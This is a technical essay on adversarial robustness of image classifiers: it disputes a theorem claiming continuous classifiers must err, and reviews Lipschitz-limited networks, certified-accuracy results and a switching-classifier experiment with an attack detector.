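If continuity forces no error, the theorem that Barati and colleagues use to argue otherwise must either fail or concern something else. In a revised version of their paper, which cites work from 2025, Theorem III.1 is a claim about existence, and the two-part result on smoothing problems has become a step in its proof. The theorem concerns a domain of holomorphy $\Omega$ and a decision boundary $M$ that is, on each patch, the zero set of a holomorphic function $f_k$. This assumption excludes boundaries with sharp corners, which were open to objection in the earlier version. According to the theorem, a continuous PAC classifier exists on $\Omega$ if and only if a single holomorphic function on all of $\Omega$ has $M$ as its zero set.

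Nobody seems to have published a reply to the theorem, and a search of the preprint server that hosts the paper finds only the paper itself. But several steps in the theorem's proof can be checked with elementary mathematics.

**Zero sets.** For every closed set $M$, the distance $d(x,M)$ is a continuous function that is zero on $M$ and nowhere else, contrary to Barati and colleagues' statement that some surfaces have no such function. A function that also meets the matching condition of the second Cousin problem may not exist. As the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' entry *Cousin problems* defines this condition, the quotient of the global function and each local function $f_k$ must be holomorphic and nowhere zero, including on $M$. In the continuous version, the quotient must be continuous and nowhere zero.

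The distance function fails this condition even in the simplest case. Let $M$ be the point 0 in the complex plane, with the local function $z=re^{i\theta}$. The distance to $M$ is $r$, and the quotient $r/z=e^{-i\theta}$ approaches a different value along each direction, so it has no continuous extension to 0. A classifier does not need such an extension, because its labels depend only on the sign of its score.

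The proof of the theorem fails at the same place. It starts from a real-valued continuous classifier $h$ and treats $f_k/h$ as a continuous solution of the ratio problem. On a small circle around a simple zero of $f_k$, the angle of $f_k$ makes one full turn, while $h$ is real and nonzero, so its sign stays fixed. The angle of $f_k/h$ therefore also makes one full turn, which is impossible for a function that is continuous and nowhere zero on the disc inside the circle.

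**Dimension.** A complex equation amounts to two real ones, so $M$ has two real dimensions fewer than $\Omega$. It can no more divide $\Omega$ into two parts than a line can divide three-dimensional space, since there is always a way round it. If the label changes only at $M$ and $\Omega$ is connected, all points outside $M$ have the same label, and a continuous classifier for them always exists. The holomorphic function does not always exist. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics gives an example in the domain

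$$|z_1^2+z_2^2+z_3^2-1|<1,$$

which is a domain of holomorphy. On the plane $z_2=iz_1$, the first two squares cancel and the condition becomes $|z_3^2-1|<1$. This leaves two separate pieces, one around $z_3=1$ and one around $z_3=-1$. No holomorphic function on the domain has just one of these pieces as its zero set, even if we allow zeros of higher order. The distance to the piece is still a continuous score that is zero exactly there and positive elsewhere, so the equivalence in Theorem III.1 is false as stated.

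The real points of this example fill a ball of radius $\sqrt2$ without its centre. The piece around $z_3=1$ meets them in a straight segment from the centre to the surface, which cannot be the boundary between two classes.

The other direction of the theorem has a related fault. Given a holomorphic $f$ with zero set $M$, Barati and colleagues use the score $|f|\,t$, where $t$ is the correct label. With $f(z)=z-0.5$ and real inputs, this score is $x-0.5$, which is continuous. In the complex plane, the two labels must also meet at points other than 0.5, for example along the line where the real part is 0.5. At those other points $|f|$ is positive, so the score jumps. The construction does work on real inputs, which are all that classification needs.

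Even if we accept the theorem, its topological obstruction also disappears on the domain that matters most, the full cube of pixel values. On a domain of holomorphy, every second Cousin problem has a solution if and only if the cohomology group $H^2(\Omega,\mathbb Z)$ is zero. Roughly, this means that $\Omega$ has no hole like the one inside a hollow ball. The complex region above the cube is a product of strips, $0<\mathrm{Re}\,z_j<1$, which is convex and so has no holes of any kind. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics lists products of this type among the solvable cases.

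Barati and colleagues agree that the obstruction comes from holes, and they suggest that natural images occupy a more complicated domain than the cube.

Holes in the domain do not matter for real-valued scores, because the difference problem always has a solution that joins the local scores into a weighted average, $\sum_k\rho_kh_k$. If all the local scores covering an input have the correct sign, so does their average. For a convex loss, such as the squared or logistic loss, the loss of an average is at most the average of the losses. So if every local score has a loss of at most $\tau$ throughout its patch, as the PAC condition requires, the joined score has a loss of at most $\tau$ everywhere. A finite PAC covering by continuous real-valued scores therefore gives a single continuous PAC score, whatever the shape of the domain.

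When discussing Yang and colleagues' work, Barati and colleagues accepted this kind of averaging for regression but not for classification. Averaging scores that agree on the label does not move the decision boundary, although some corrections by subtraction do. The ratio problem is also harmless here, because two real scores with the same sign have a positive ratio, which has only one real logarithm. The mismatch by multiples of $2\pi i$ therefore cannot arise.

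### What survives of the argument

Barati and colleagues are right that a continuous score cannot stay close to −1 on one side of a boundary and close to +1 on the other all the way up to the boundary. They are also right that good average performance can hide failures that an attacker would find. Neither point implies a loss of accuracy, but joining local scores can make the combined score steeper. Suppose two local scores are constant, at 0.8 and 3, and their patches overlap in a strip 0.1 wide. Both give the same label, but any continuous score that equals each of them on its own side of the strip has to climb by 2.2 within it, which takes a slope of at least 22 somewhere in the strip.

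A limit on slope can therefore rule out a joined score even though it allows every local one. A limit on network size can do the same, as can a restriction to sums of a few cosines like those in the holomorphic model. Under such restrictions, a model that switches between local classifiers might do better than a single network of the same kind. Its advantage would come from the restrictions, since continuity alone doesn't rule out the labels or the robustness.

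## Does a limit on slope cost accuracy in practice?

A limit on slope can reduce clean accuracy when the training loss also requires large margins. Suppose 5% of inputs are at 0 with label −1, and 47.5% are at each of −0.1 and 0.1 with label +1. We minimise the average hinge loss, $\max(0,\,1-yf(x))$, over all score functions $f$ with slope at most $L$.

The score $L(|x|-0.05)$ gives every input the right label for any positive $L$, but for small $L$ it is far from having the lowest loss. If we raise all three scores by a small amount $t$, the loss grows by at most $0.05t$ because of the input at 0, and falls by $0.95t$ because of the other two, as long as their scores are below 1. The best score therefore equals 1 at both outer points and is as low at 0 as the slope limit allows, which gives

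$$f(0)=1-0.1L\quad\text{for }L\le20.$$

| Slope limit $L$ | Best $f(0)$ | Clean accuracy of the best score | Its hinge loss | Hinge loss of $L(\lvert x\rvert-0.05)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 95% | 0.095 | 0.95 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 95% | 0.075 | 0.75 |
| 15 | −0.5 | 100% | 0.025 | 0.25 |
| 20 | −1 | 100% | 0 | 0 |

Below $L=10$, the score that minimises the loss misclassifies every input at 0, although a perfect classifier with the same slope exists. The error comes from the margin that the hinge loss requires. A score of 1 with slope at most $L$ cannot change sign within a distance of $1/L$, so zero hinge loss amounts to robustness at radius $1/L$. When $L$ is below 10, this radius exceeds 0.1, the distance between the classes, and clean accuracy falls. When $L$ is between 10 and 20, the radius is more than half that distance but less than all of it, so the loss cannot reach zero, but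 every label is still correct. The CIFAR-10 samples have the same two thresholds for large perturbations.

### Temperature and margin

Reducing the required margin works as well as raising the slope limit. If we replace the 1 in the hinge loss with $m$, the best score at 0 becomes $m-0.1L$, and with $L=1$ every label is right when $m$ is below 0.1.

The logistic loss has a similar setting, the *temperature* $\tau$, in $\ln(1+e^{-\tau yf(x)})$. Multiplying the score by $\tau$ inside the loss has the same effect as raising the slope limit by that factor. In the example with $L=1$, the input at 0 gets the right label only if $\tau$ exceeds $10\ln37$, or about 36, whereas standard software sets $\tau$ to 1. The default does little harm to an ordinary network, which can always lower the loss by making its score steeper. Béthune and colleagues prove that if such a network's logistic loss tends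 to zero in training, its Lipschitz constant grows without bound. They blame the default temperature for part of the poor reputation of networks with a slope limit. In their toy problem, each class has 90% of its inputs in a large cluster and 10% in a small one, and at low temperatures the trained network treats the small cluster as noise.

They also varied the temperature on CIFAR-10, using a convolutional network with 1.6 million weights and a slope of at most 1. Certified accuracy here is for $\ell_2$ perturbations. The last column gives accuracy under a PGD attack.

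| Temperature $\tau$ | Clean | Certified, 36/255 | Certified, 72/255 | Certified, 108/255 | Attacked, 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 40.6% | 37.0% | 33.5% | 29.7% | 35.1% |
| 0.5 | 45.0% | 39.8% | 34.8% | 30.4% | 36.9% |
| 1 | 51.0% | 43.3% | 36.2% | 29.3% | 40.4% |
| 2 | 56.8% | 44.6% | 33.0% | 23.1% | 45.7% |
| 4 | 62.1% | 42.9% | 25.5% | 13.1% | 44.3% |
| 8 | 62.8% | 30.8% | 10.0% | 2.0% | 38.8% |

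Clean accuracy rises by 22 points from the top row to the bottom, although the architecture and its slope limit are the same throughout. The best temperature for certified accuracy falls from 2 to 1 to 0.5 as the radius grows, because a larger radius needs a larger margin. The last two columns show that certified accuracy overstates the loss of robustness at high temperatures. Between the first row and the last, certified accuracy at 108/255 falls from 29.7% to 2.0%, but accuracy under attack rises slightly. The network with the highest temperature may be about as robust as the one with the lowest, but its margins are too small to certify this.

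A shortage of examples explains little of the low accuracy at low temperatures, where the margin requirement is strong and accuracy levels off early as the training set grows. Going from 2% of the training set to all of it raised clean accuracy from 33.8% to 40.6% at $\tau=0.25$, compared with a rise from 37.8% to 62.8% at $\tau=8$.

An even smaller network, with 0.4 million weights and a slope of at most 1, reached 88.2% on CIFAR-10 when trained with altered copies of the pictures and a loss tuned for accuracy. It used none of the usual aids, such as batch normalisation, dropout or residual connections. In another test, Béthune and colleagues gave the CIFAR-100 training pictures random labels and trained a network with slope 1 until it reproduced 99.96% of them, so the slope limit did not prevent the network from fitting nearly all 50,000 arbitrary labels. The loss again affected the margins.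 On these training pictures, certified accuracy at 36/255 was 38% with cross-entropy at $\tau=256$ and 91% with a loss that combines the hinge loss with a reward for the average margin.

### Limits that come from the architecture

So far the score could be any function with a bounded slope. In real networks, engineers usually limit the slope of each layer separately, since the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants bounds the slope of the whole network. This method can exclude functions that satisfy the overall limit.

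Huster, Chiang and Chadha (2018), in *Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples*, demonstrate the problem with the absolute value function. The ReLU, the most common nonlinear step in neural networks, replaces negative numbers with zero, and

$$|x|=\mathrm{ReLU}(x)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-x).$$

The first layer computes $x$ and $-x$ and has a constant of 1 in the maximum norm. The last layer adds two numbers and has a constant of 2. The product gives a bound of 2, although $|x|$ has slope 1. The bound is too high because it allows for both ReLUs being active at once, which never happens.

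No other arrangement of ReLU layers does better. Huster and colleagues prove that if the product of the layer constants is at most $k$, then along any line through the input space (with inputs measured in the maximum norm) the slope $f'$ of the score satisfies

$$\mathrm{TV}(f')+|f'(-\infty)|+|f'(\infty)|\le 2k,$$

where $\mathrm{TV}(f')$ is the sum of all changes in slope. For $|x|$ the left side is $2+1+1=4$, so $k$ must be at least 2. A zigzag with slopes of ±1 and ten corners needs $k\ge11$, and a sine wave that goes on forever needs an infinite $k$.

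The perfect classifier in the opening example is a shifted absolute value, so this limit applies to it. A ReLU network held to $k$ can use $\tfrac k2(|x|-0.05)$, which still gets every label right but with half the margin. Under the hinge loss, the network therefore misclassifies the input at 0 until $k$ reaches 20, instead of 10.

Huster and colleagues saw signs of this on MNIST, where they trained a two-layer network with a penalty on the product of its layer constants. On both training and test images, raising the penalty lowered clean accuracy and eventually stopped improving the certified radius, which suggests underfitting. Bounding the two layers together instead of separately recovers the correct slope of 1 for $|x|$ and gave better results on MNIST, but this bound also becomes loose for functions that oscillate.

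Anil, Lucas and Grosse (2018), in *Sorting Out Lipschitz Function Approximation*, trace the difficulty to shrinking gradients. If every layer has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, the gradient can shrink but not grow as it passes back through the network. The network can therefore compute a score whose slope is 1 almost everywhere, such as a signed distance function, only if no layer shrinks the gradient. Anil and colleagues prove that such a score must be linear if the weight matrices have Euclidean norm at most 1 and the activation functions act on one number at a time and never decrease. A ReLU, for example, preserves the full gradient only where its input is positive, and there it returns its input unchanged.

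Their remedy is *GroupSort*, which divides the numbers in a layer into groups and sorts each group. Sorting only reorders the numbers, so it preserves the length of the gradient. With groups of two, the absolute value takes three steps:

1. The first layer turns $x$ into the pair $(x/\sqrt2,\,-x/\sqrt2)$.
2. Sorting in descending order gives $(|x|/\sqrt2,\,-|x|/\sqrt2)$.
3. The last layer multiplies the two by $1/\sqrt2$ and $-1/\sqrt2$ and adds them, which gives $|x|$.

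Anil and colleagues prove that GroupSort networks can approximate any real-valued function of slope at most 1 as closely as we like, if the weights satisfy certain norm limits. In practice, they and others use orthogonal weight matrices, which preserve Euclidean length, and the theorem does not cover these. Béthune and colleagues report that neither group has yet found a function that networks with orthogonal weights fail to approximate.

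ReLU networks can also avoid this limitation if they have residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output. The layer $x-2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ equals $-|x|$, and its slope is never more than 1. Brau and colleagues report that *Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets* (Murari, Furuya and Schönlieb, 2025) proves that residual ReLU networks with slope at most 1 can approximate every real-valued function with slope at most 1 on a bounded set. All these theorems cover a single score. Brau and colleagues know of no equivalent for the vectors of scores that classifiers with more than two classes normally produce.

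Standard Lipschitz networks face a stricter limit in the maximum norm, $\ell_\infty$. *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* (2022) considers inputs made of $d$ zeros and ones, with a label that depends only on the number of ones. Any two inputs with different labels are at distance 1 in this norm, so a suitable score of slope 1 certifies a radius of ½. But for every labelling rule of this kind that uses both labels, there is a data set on which no standard Lipschitz network can certify a radius above $1/(2d)$. For 784 inputs, the size of an MNIST picture, that is about 0.0006. A likely reason is that the absolute values of the weights into each unit can add up to at most 1, so if all $d$ inputs matter equally, changing one of them moves the unit by at most $1/d$.

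MNIST pictures are nearly black and white, so the result may explain why standard Lipschitz networks certify so little on them in the maximum norm. It cannot apply to networks that sort, because Anil and colleagues' approximation theorem covers this norm. For example, the function that returns the largest of $d$ numbers has slope 1 in this norm, and a network can compute it by repeatedly sorting pairs.

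### From a margin to a certificate

Most current work on slope-limited networks uses the $\ell_2$ norm. Let $F(x)$ be the vector of class scores, with slope at most $L$, and let $M(x)$ be the difference between the highest score and the second highest. No perturbation shorter than

$$\frac{M(x)}{\sqrt2\,L}$$

can change the label. The factor $\sqrt2$ is the length of the vector $(1,-1)$, which gives the difference between two scores when multiplied with them. For example, if the two highest scores are 0.9 and 0.5 and the slope is at most 1, the certified radius is $0.4/\sqrt2=0.283$, just over 72/255. Certifying 36/255 takes a difference of 0.2.

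The margin alone means little if the slope is unknown. Brau and colleagues plot an ordinary network's margin around one CIFAR-10 image. The margin is 10.2 at the image and falls to zero within a distance of about 0.07. A network with slope 1 certifies a radius of about 0.24 for the same image.

A certificate also depends on a valid upper bound on $L$. Some methods estimate a layer's constant by power iteration, which approaches the true value from below, so stopping early makes the certified radius too large. Brau and colleagues describe a demonstration in which flawed code certified 98.42% of MNIST test images at a radius of 1.58, while attacks within that radius succeeded on a larger share. Layers that are orthogonal by construction don't need this estimate, though rounding errors remain.

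### What slope-limited networks achieve

*Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2025) introduces BRONet, one of two recent designs that lead on the standard benchmarks. BRONet builds each orthogonal matrix from a smaller unrestricted matrix $V$ using the formula $I-2V(V^\top V)^{-1}V^\top$, without iterative approximation. The resulting matrix reverses some directions and leaves the rest unchanged.

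Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) present the newer design in *LipNeXt*. Their training procedure moves each weight matrix along the surface of orthogonal matrices, and a periodic correction removes the small numerical errors that take it off the surface. They also had to replace the convolutions, which combine neighbouring pixels. They prove that a filter acting on one channel of a picture preserves all distances only if it has a single nonzero entry, equal to 1 or −1. Such a filter only shifts the channel and possibly reverses its sign. LipNeXt therefore shifts some channels by one position and mixes them with orthogonal matrices. Its nonlinear step is the absolute value, applied to three quarters of the channels.

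The table compares both with the most accurate ordinary networks from Bunzel's survey. Some of the networks also trained on images generated by a diffusion model.

| Data set | Network | Generated pictures | Clean | Certified, 36/255 | Certified, 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | BRONet, 68 million weights | no | 81.6% | 70.6% | 42.5% |
| | BRONet, 68 million | yes | 87.2% | 78.3% | 54.5% |
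| | LipNeXt, 64 million | no | 81.5% | 71.2% | 45.9% |
| | LipNeXt, 256 million | no | 85.0% | 73.2% | 43.3% |
| | LipNeXt, 256 million | yes | 88.2% | 79.2% | 54.9% |
| | LipNeXt, 512 million | yes | 92.7% | 81.7% | 55.8% |
| | Ordinary, best published | – | 99.50% | – | – |
| ImageNet | BRONet, 86 million | no | 49.3% | 37.6% | 19.6% |
| | BRONet, 86 million | yes | 52.3% | 40.7% | 21.6% |
| | LipNeXt, 1 billion | no | 55.9% | 40.3% | – |
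| | LipNeXt, 2 billion | no | 57.0% | 41.2% | – |
| | Ordinary, best published | – | 91.00% | – | – |

The best slope-limited networks are 6.8 points less accurate than the best ordinary network on CIFAR-10 and 34 points less accurate on ImageNet. They are also less accurate than adversarially trained transformers, which reach 95.76% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 83.9% on ImageNet and withstand attacks that are much larger in $\ell_2$ length on most pictures. The ImageNet transformer had far more pictures to learn from, so the comparison is uneven. Even so, the 27-point gap on ImageNet between the two kinds of robust network suggests that much of the loss comes from making robustness provable through a slope limit.

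A limit on slope also rules out standard attention layers, which are not Lipschitz. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks. Menon, Franco and Günnemann (2025), in *LIPSHIFT*, replaced attention with channel shifts and reached 73.6% clean and 65.2% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 with generated pictures. They compared this with a residual convolutional network of the same size, 49 million weights, which reached 87.0% and 78.1%. Both networks have known slopes, so the 13-point difference must come from the architecture and the training.

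### BRONet's capacity argument

Lai and colleagues attribute the difficulty of training such networks to limited capacity. They use a *ramp loss*, which is 1 for a wrong label and falls to 0 as the margin on the correct side grows to $\gamma$. Let $\hat R_\gamma(f)$ be its average over $n$ training pictures and $P_e$ the network's probability of error on new pictures. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

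$$\hat R_\gamma(f)\;\ge\;P_e-2\,\mathfrak R-3\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

The *Rademacher complexity* $\mathfrak R$ measures how well the losses of the available networks can match random signs. For networks of slope at most $L$, Lai and colleagues bound it by $L/\gamma$ times the average length of the input vectors. A lower slope limit lowers this bound, and when $\mathfrak R$ is low, the training loss cannot fall far below $P_e$. They conclude that a slope-limited network cannot have large margins on every picture at once.

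The inequality relates the training loss to the network's own error on new pictures, so it does not show that a slope limit causes wrong labels. If that error is small, the training loss may be small too. The bound on $\mathfrak R$ is also too loose to be useful. A CIFAR-10 picture with pixel values around 0.5 has length 28, so for $L=1$ and $\gamma=0.2$ the bound is about 140, and the inequality only requires the training loss to be above roughly −280. The true complexity may be much lower, but the argument does not show by how much.

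The argument did lead to a useful change in the loss. An earlier method added a reward that grows with the margin of every correctly labelled picture, without limit. Lai and colleagues instead use the *logit annealing loss*,

$$-T\,(1-p)^\beta\ln p,$$

where $p$ is the probability that the network assigns to the correct class after an offset has been subtracted from that class's score. They divide the scores by $T$, so a high $T$ acts like a low $\tau$. The factor $(1-p)^\beta$ reduces the loss on pictures that already have a comfortable margin. With $\beta=2$, it is 0.25 at $p=0.5$ and 0.01 at $p=0.9$. In the opening example, the inputs at ±0.1 determined the score at 0 because they were far more numerous, and a factor of this kind weakens their pull once their own margins are large enough.

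On ImageNet, changing only the loss raised clean accuracy from 47.3% to 47.8% and certified accuracy at 108/255 from 16.9% to 18.7%, so the earlier loss was responsible for a small part of the shortfall. The new loss made less difference on CIFAR-10, where it raised the larger BRONet's clean accuracy by 0.6 points and lowered its certified accuracy at 108/255 by 0.5 points.

### Clean and certified accuracy in larger networks

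Hu and colleagues found that enlarging LipNeXt can raise clean accuracy while lowering certified accuracy when training data are scarce. On CIFAR-10 without generated images, going from 64 to 256 million weights raised clean accuracy by 3.5 points and certified accuracy at 36/255 by 2.0, but lowered certified accuracy at 108/255 by 2.6. With still larger networks, clean accuracy continued to rise while certified accuracy fell. They attribute this to robust overfitting on a small training set, and their results with more data support that explanation. When they added generated images, going from 256 to 512 million weights raised clean accuracy by 4.5 points and also raised certified accuracy at all three radii tested.

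On ImageNet, larger networks generally had higher clean and certified accuracy. Hu and colleagues ran their most systematic tests on 400 of the classes, with a certification radius of 1. Making a 32-layer network four times as wide raised clean accuracy from 40.5% to 51.7% and certified accuracy from 22.9% to 30.0%. Extra depth helped less, and going from 64 to 128 layers slightly lowered certified accuracy. On the full data set, doubling the network from one to two billion weights raised both accuracies by only about one point, so increasing size alone is an inefficient way to close a gap of 34 points.

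In the same experiments, training for a larger margin lowered clean accuracy. The two-billion-weight network reached 57.0% when trained for a radius of 36/255 and 41.0% when trained for a radius of 1, with a slope limit of 1 both times. Spread evenly over a colour picture 224 pixels square, a change of radius 1 alters each value by less than one step of the 256-level scale. So faint a change is unlikely to turn many pictures into members of another class, so a real conflict between robustness and accuracy probably doesn't explain the 16 lost points. More probably, the network cannot produce margins that large without misclassifying some of the pictures, as in the opening example.

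### How much of the gap is approximation error

A slope limit adds no approximation error for clean accuracy alone, because rescaling a score doesn't change its labels. It can add some when a margin is also required, but at the usual radii, most pictures are far enough from those of other classes to avoid this. Huster and colleagues measured the $\ell_2$ distance from CIFAR-10 pictures to the nearest picture of another class, and for 95% of them it was at least 4.58. Half of that is 2.29, about sixteen times the usual radius of 36/255. There is therefore a function of slope 1 that has the required margins on nearly all of these pictures. If a network falls short on them, the cause must be its architecture or its training.

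The CIFAR-10 results allow a rough division of the gap. The LipNeXt network with 256 million weights and no generated pictures is 14.5 points less accurate than the best ordinary network:

- Adding generated pictures recovers 3.2 points. The architecture stays the same, so this part was estimation error.
- Doubling the number of weights recovers another 4.5. This part was approximation error due to limited size, unless the larger network was simply easier to optimise.
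- The other 6.8 points remain unexplained. They are a ceiling on what the slope limit and the margin requirement together cost the largest network, and part of them probably comes from too little data and too small a network, since both kinds of accuracy were still rising.

The division depends on the order of the steps, because a larger network gains more when it has more data. Approximation error seems small on the training set, since the slope-limited networks of Prach and Lampert and of Béthune and colleagues fitted their training images almost perfectly.

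No such division is possible for ImageNet. Training on generated images raised BRONet's clean accuracy by 3.0 points, and the gains from width show that smaller networks lost accuracy because of their size. Hu and colleagues also describe earlier slope-limited networks as underfitting even CIFAR-100, which indicates approximation or optimisation error. But these effects account for only part of the 34 points. Training LipNeXt on ImageNet with a high temperature and no offset would help to separate the causes of the rest, since any clean accuracy it regained would have been lost to the margin requirement rather than the architecture.

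Slope-limited and ordinary networks both have continuous scores, so continuity cannot explain any of the gap in clean accuracy between them.

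## Do the experiments show that discontinuous classifiers do better?

Barati and colleagues found that two classifiers with a switch between them made fewer mistakes than a single classifier trained to do both jobs. The difference was at most 2.7 percentage points. A continuous score could have matched the pair exactly, so this gap is not evidence against continuity. Other researchers have built networks that switch or jump, but their results don't show that the jumps caused the gains.

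### Separating attacked from natural pictures

The experiment needs two sets of pictures that do not overlap, with an accurate classifier for each. Barati and colleagues used natural pictures for one set and a selection of attacked pictures for the other. To select the attacked pictures, they trained a holomorphic classifier on natural pictures. It computes a complex number $u_j(x)$ for each class $j$ and assigns the class with the largest $|u_j(x)|$. Each $u_j(x)$ is a weighted sum of fixed waves over small groups of pixels, and training adjusts only the weights.

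The classifier has an extra class with a fixed magnitude of 1, which it outputs wherever every $|u_j(x)|$ is below 1. No training picture belongs to this class, so training pushes natural pictures out of that region. An attacked picture that lands in the region counts as detected.

The attack used 40 steps of PGD with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.3. When the attacker knew about the extra class, the detector caught 40.9% of the attacked pictures from MNIST and 45.8% of those from Fashion-MNIST, a set of small grey pictures of clothing. Of the pictures it flagged, 90.8% and 93.4%, respectively, had been attacked. Hiding the extra class from the attacker raised the share caught by only 1.3 points on each data set. The detected pictures make up the *hard* set.

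### Three classifiers and their accuracies

Barati and colleagues then trained three classifiers of the same holomorphic type: $h$ on natural pictures, $f$ on hard ones and $g$ on both. The table gives their accuracy on new pictures of each kind.

| Classifier | MNIST, natural | MNIST, hard | Fashion-MNIST, natural | Fashion-MNIST, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $h$ (natural) | 89.0% | 0.0% | 75.5% | 0.0% |
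| $f$ (hard) | 30.2% | 90.0% | 36.1% | 75.2% |
| $g$ (both) | 88.6% | 88.0% | 72.8% | 74.1% |

A switch that sends every natural picture to $h$ and every hard one to $f$ gets the best accuracy in each column of the table. On MNIST, $g$ is less accurate than this switch by 0.4 points on natural pictures and 2.0 points on hard ones. On Fashion-MNIST, the drops are 2.7 and 1.1 points. The paper's text gives the MNIST drops as 1% and 3%, which does not match the table even as percentages of the accuracies of $h$ and $f$ (0.4% and 2.2%).

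The attack that produced the hard pictures targeted a classifier trained on natural ones, which is why $h$ gets none of them right. Barati and colleagues did not attack $f$, $g$ or the switching pair, so the figures for hard pictures are not robust accuracies. They note that an attacker with access to $h$, $f$ and the switch could evade both classifiers, and take this as a sign that several regions near the natural pictures are hard to handle with a continuous classifier.

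They also ran the four attacks in AutoAttack against the original classifier. On MNIST, the detector caught between 25.1% and 62.2% of the attacked pictures, and $f$ correctly labelled between 50.7% and 86.2% of those. Multiplying the two rates for each attack gives the share of attacked pictures that the switch would detect and label correctly, which is 22% to 34% on MNIST and 19% to 25% on Fashion-MNIST. The undetected pictures would still go to $h$.

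The CIFAR-10 experiment failed at the first step. The holomorphic classifier reached only 25.0% clean accuracy (random guessing gives 10%), and PGD found no adversarial examples for it, so there was no hard set to train on. Barati and colleagues draw no conclusion about CIFAR-10.

Even 89.0% is low for MNIST, where the nearest-neighbour classifier reaches 96.92% with $\ell_2$ distances. Training changes only the weights on fixed features in the three classifiers, and a penalty on the mean squared slope restricts them further. They can represent only a tiny part of all continuous functions, so the extra errors of $g$ could easily come from limited size or from the penalty.

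### The significance tests

To measure the continuity bias, Barati and colleagues replaced the holomorphic classifiers with ordinary ReLU networks of about 0.8 million weights and dropped the slope penalty. They turned each data set into two-class problems and compared the loss of $g$ with that of the switching pair on batches of 32 natural and 32 hard pictures. They repeated this 20 times. If $\bar\varepsilon$ is the mean gap in loss and $\sigma$ its standard deviation, the test statistic is

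$$T=\frac{\bar\varepsilon}{\sigma}\sqrt{20},$$

and a value above 2.54 is significant at the 1% level. As a control, they ran the same comparison on a regression task in which the targets were the outputs of randomly initialised networks, which are continuous.

| Data set | $T$, classification | $T$, regression control |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10.77 | 2.10 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 5.21 | 1.41 |
| Kuzushiji-MNIST (Japanese characters) | 5.60 | 1.69 |
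| EMNIST (digits only) | 7.61 | 2.43 |

All four classification results are well above the threshold, and all four controls are below it. But the EMNIST control is only 0.11 below it, and both it and the MNIST control would be significant at the 5% level, where the threshold is 1.73. If we treat the four controls as independent and pool them by Stouffer's method, which adds their standardised scores, the combined p-value is about 0.0002. The pair therefore seems to have a small advantage even when the target is continuous. By Barati and colleagues' criterion, a positive gap in the control makes the experiment inconclusive.

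Another problem is that the test measures the average loss of a single trained network, $g$, over a batch, rather than the continuity bias, which is the smallest worst-case loss that continuous functions can reach. A high loss for $g$ doesn't rule out a lower loss for other continuous functions.

### A continuous score that matches the pair

By Tietze's extension theorem, every continuous real-valued function on a closed subset of $\mathbb R^d$ extends to a continuous function on $\mathbb R^d$. Let $A$ be the set of natural pictures and $B$ the set of hard ones. If both are closed and have no picture in common, the function that equals $h$ on $A$ and $f$ on $B$ is continuous on $A \cup B$, because no sequence of pictures in one set can approach a picture in the other. By the theorem, it then extends to a continuous function on all possible pictures. Every finite set of pictures is closed,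 so this argument applies to all the pictures tested in the experiment.

Since $h$ and $f$ already give a score to every picture, we can write the extension down:

$$F(x)=\big(1-w(x)\big)\,h(x)+w(x)\,f(x),\qquad w(x)=\frac{d(x,A)}{d(x,A)+d(x,B)}.$$

The weight $w$ is 0 on the natural pictures and 1 on the hard ones, and changes continuously in between. $F$ therefore gives the same scores as the pair on both sets, and so the same labels and the same loss under any loss function. With more than two classes, the formula applies to each class score separately. So continuity does not force the gap between $g$ and the pair.

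$F$ may be steep where a natural picture lies close to a hard one, so a limit on slope or network size could exclude it, as with other joined scores.

The theorem does not apply directly to the two regions on either side of the detector's threshold, because they touch. But we can change the weight gradually as the largest $|u_j(x)|$ falls from 1 to 0.99. The resulting score is continuous and differs from the hard switch's score only on pictures in that range.

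### Other advantages of the pair

The comparison scores $h$ on natural pictures and $f$ on hard ones, so the pair in effect has the correct set label for each picture, while $g$ has only the picture. In Tsipras and colleagues' two-class problem, a marker on every attacked input would let a classifier predict the class the weak features indicate on clean inputs and the opposite class on attacked ones. It would then be right 99.9% of the time on both, which their bound rules out without the marker. Since this information can remove the trade-off even when the data cause it, the success of a switch that has it is not evidence that continuity, rather than the data, is the cause.

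A working switch would have to rely on the detector, which sends some natural pictures to $f$. If Barati and colleagues tested the detector on equal numbers of natural and attacked pictures, it flagged about 4.1% of the natural MNIST pictures. Since $f$ is 58.8 points less accurate than $h$ on natural pictures overall, these mistakes could lower accuracy on them by 2.4 points, far more than the 0.4 points by which $h$ beats $g$. The real loss is probably smaller, because the flagged pictures have unusually weak scores and $h$ may get many of them wrong anyway.

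In the significance tests, the pair also has twice as many weights as $g$, and each of its networks has an easier task. All the networks trained for only five passes through the data, which may have been too few for $g$ to learn both tasks.

The regression controls don't correct for these advantages. Their target follows the same rule on natural and attacked pictures, so knowing which set a picture came from adds little. In the classification task, an attack changes the features a classifier relies on while the label stays the same. A fair control would keep this difficulty but use a continuous target.

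Barati and colleagues acknowledge some of these problems. They write that they had to rely on finite networks because nobody can yet train over all continuous functions. They also say they could not isolate the effects of their design choices. They hope to extend the test to colour pictures by finding a better way to divide the input space. They also cite independent evidence that *mixtures of experts*, which combine several specialised networks, can avoid the trade-off.

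### Networks that jump everywhere

*Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All* (Xiao, Zhong and Zheng, 2019) uses discontinuity as a defence. It replaces the ReLU with a function that keeps the $k$ largest values in a layer and sets the rest to zero. If $k=1$ and a small change to the picture moves a layer's two values from (3.01, 3.00) to (3.00, 3.01), the output jumps from (3.01, 0) to (0, 3.01). If the next layer subtracts the second number from the first, its result jumps from 3.01 to −3.01, whereas with ReLU it would go from 0.01 to −0.01. In a wide layer, such jumps are so dense that even a small change to a picture is likely to cause one, which leaves the attacker without a useful gradient.

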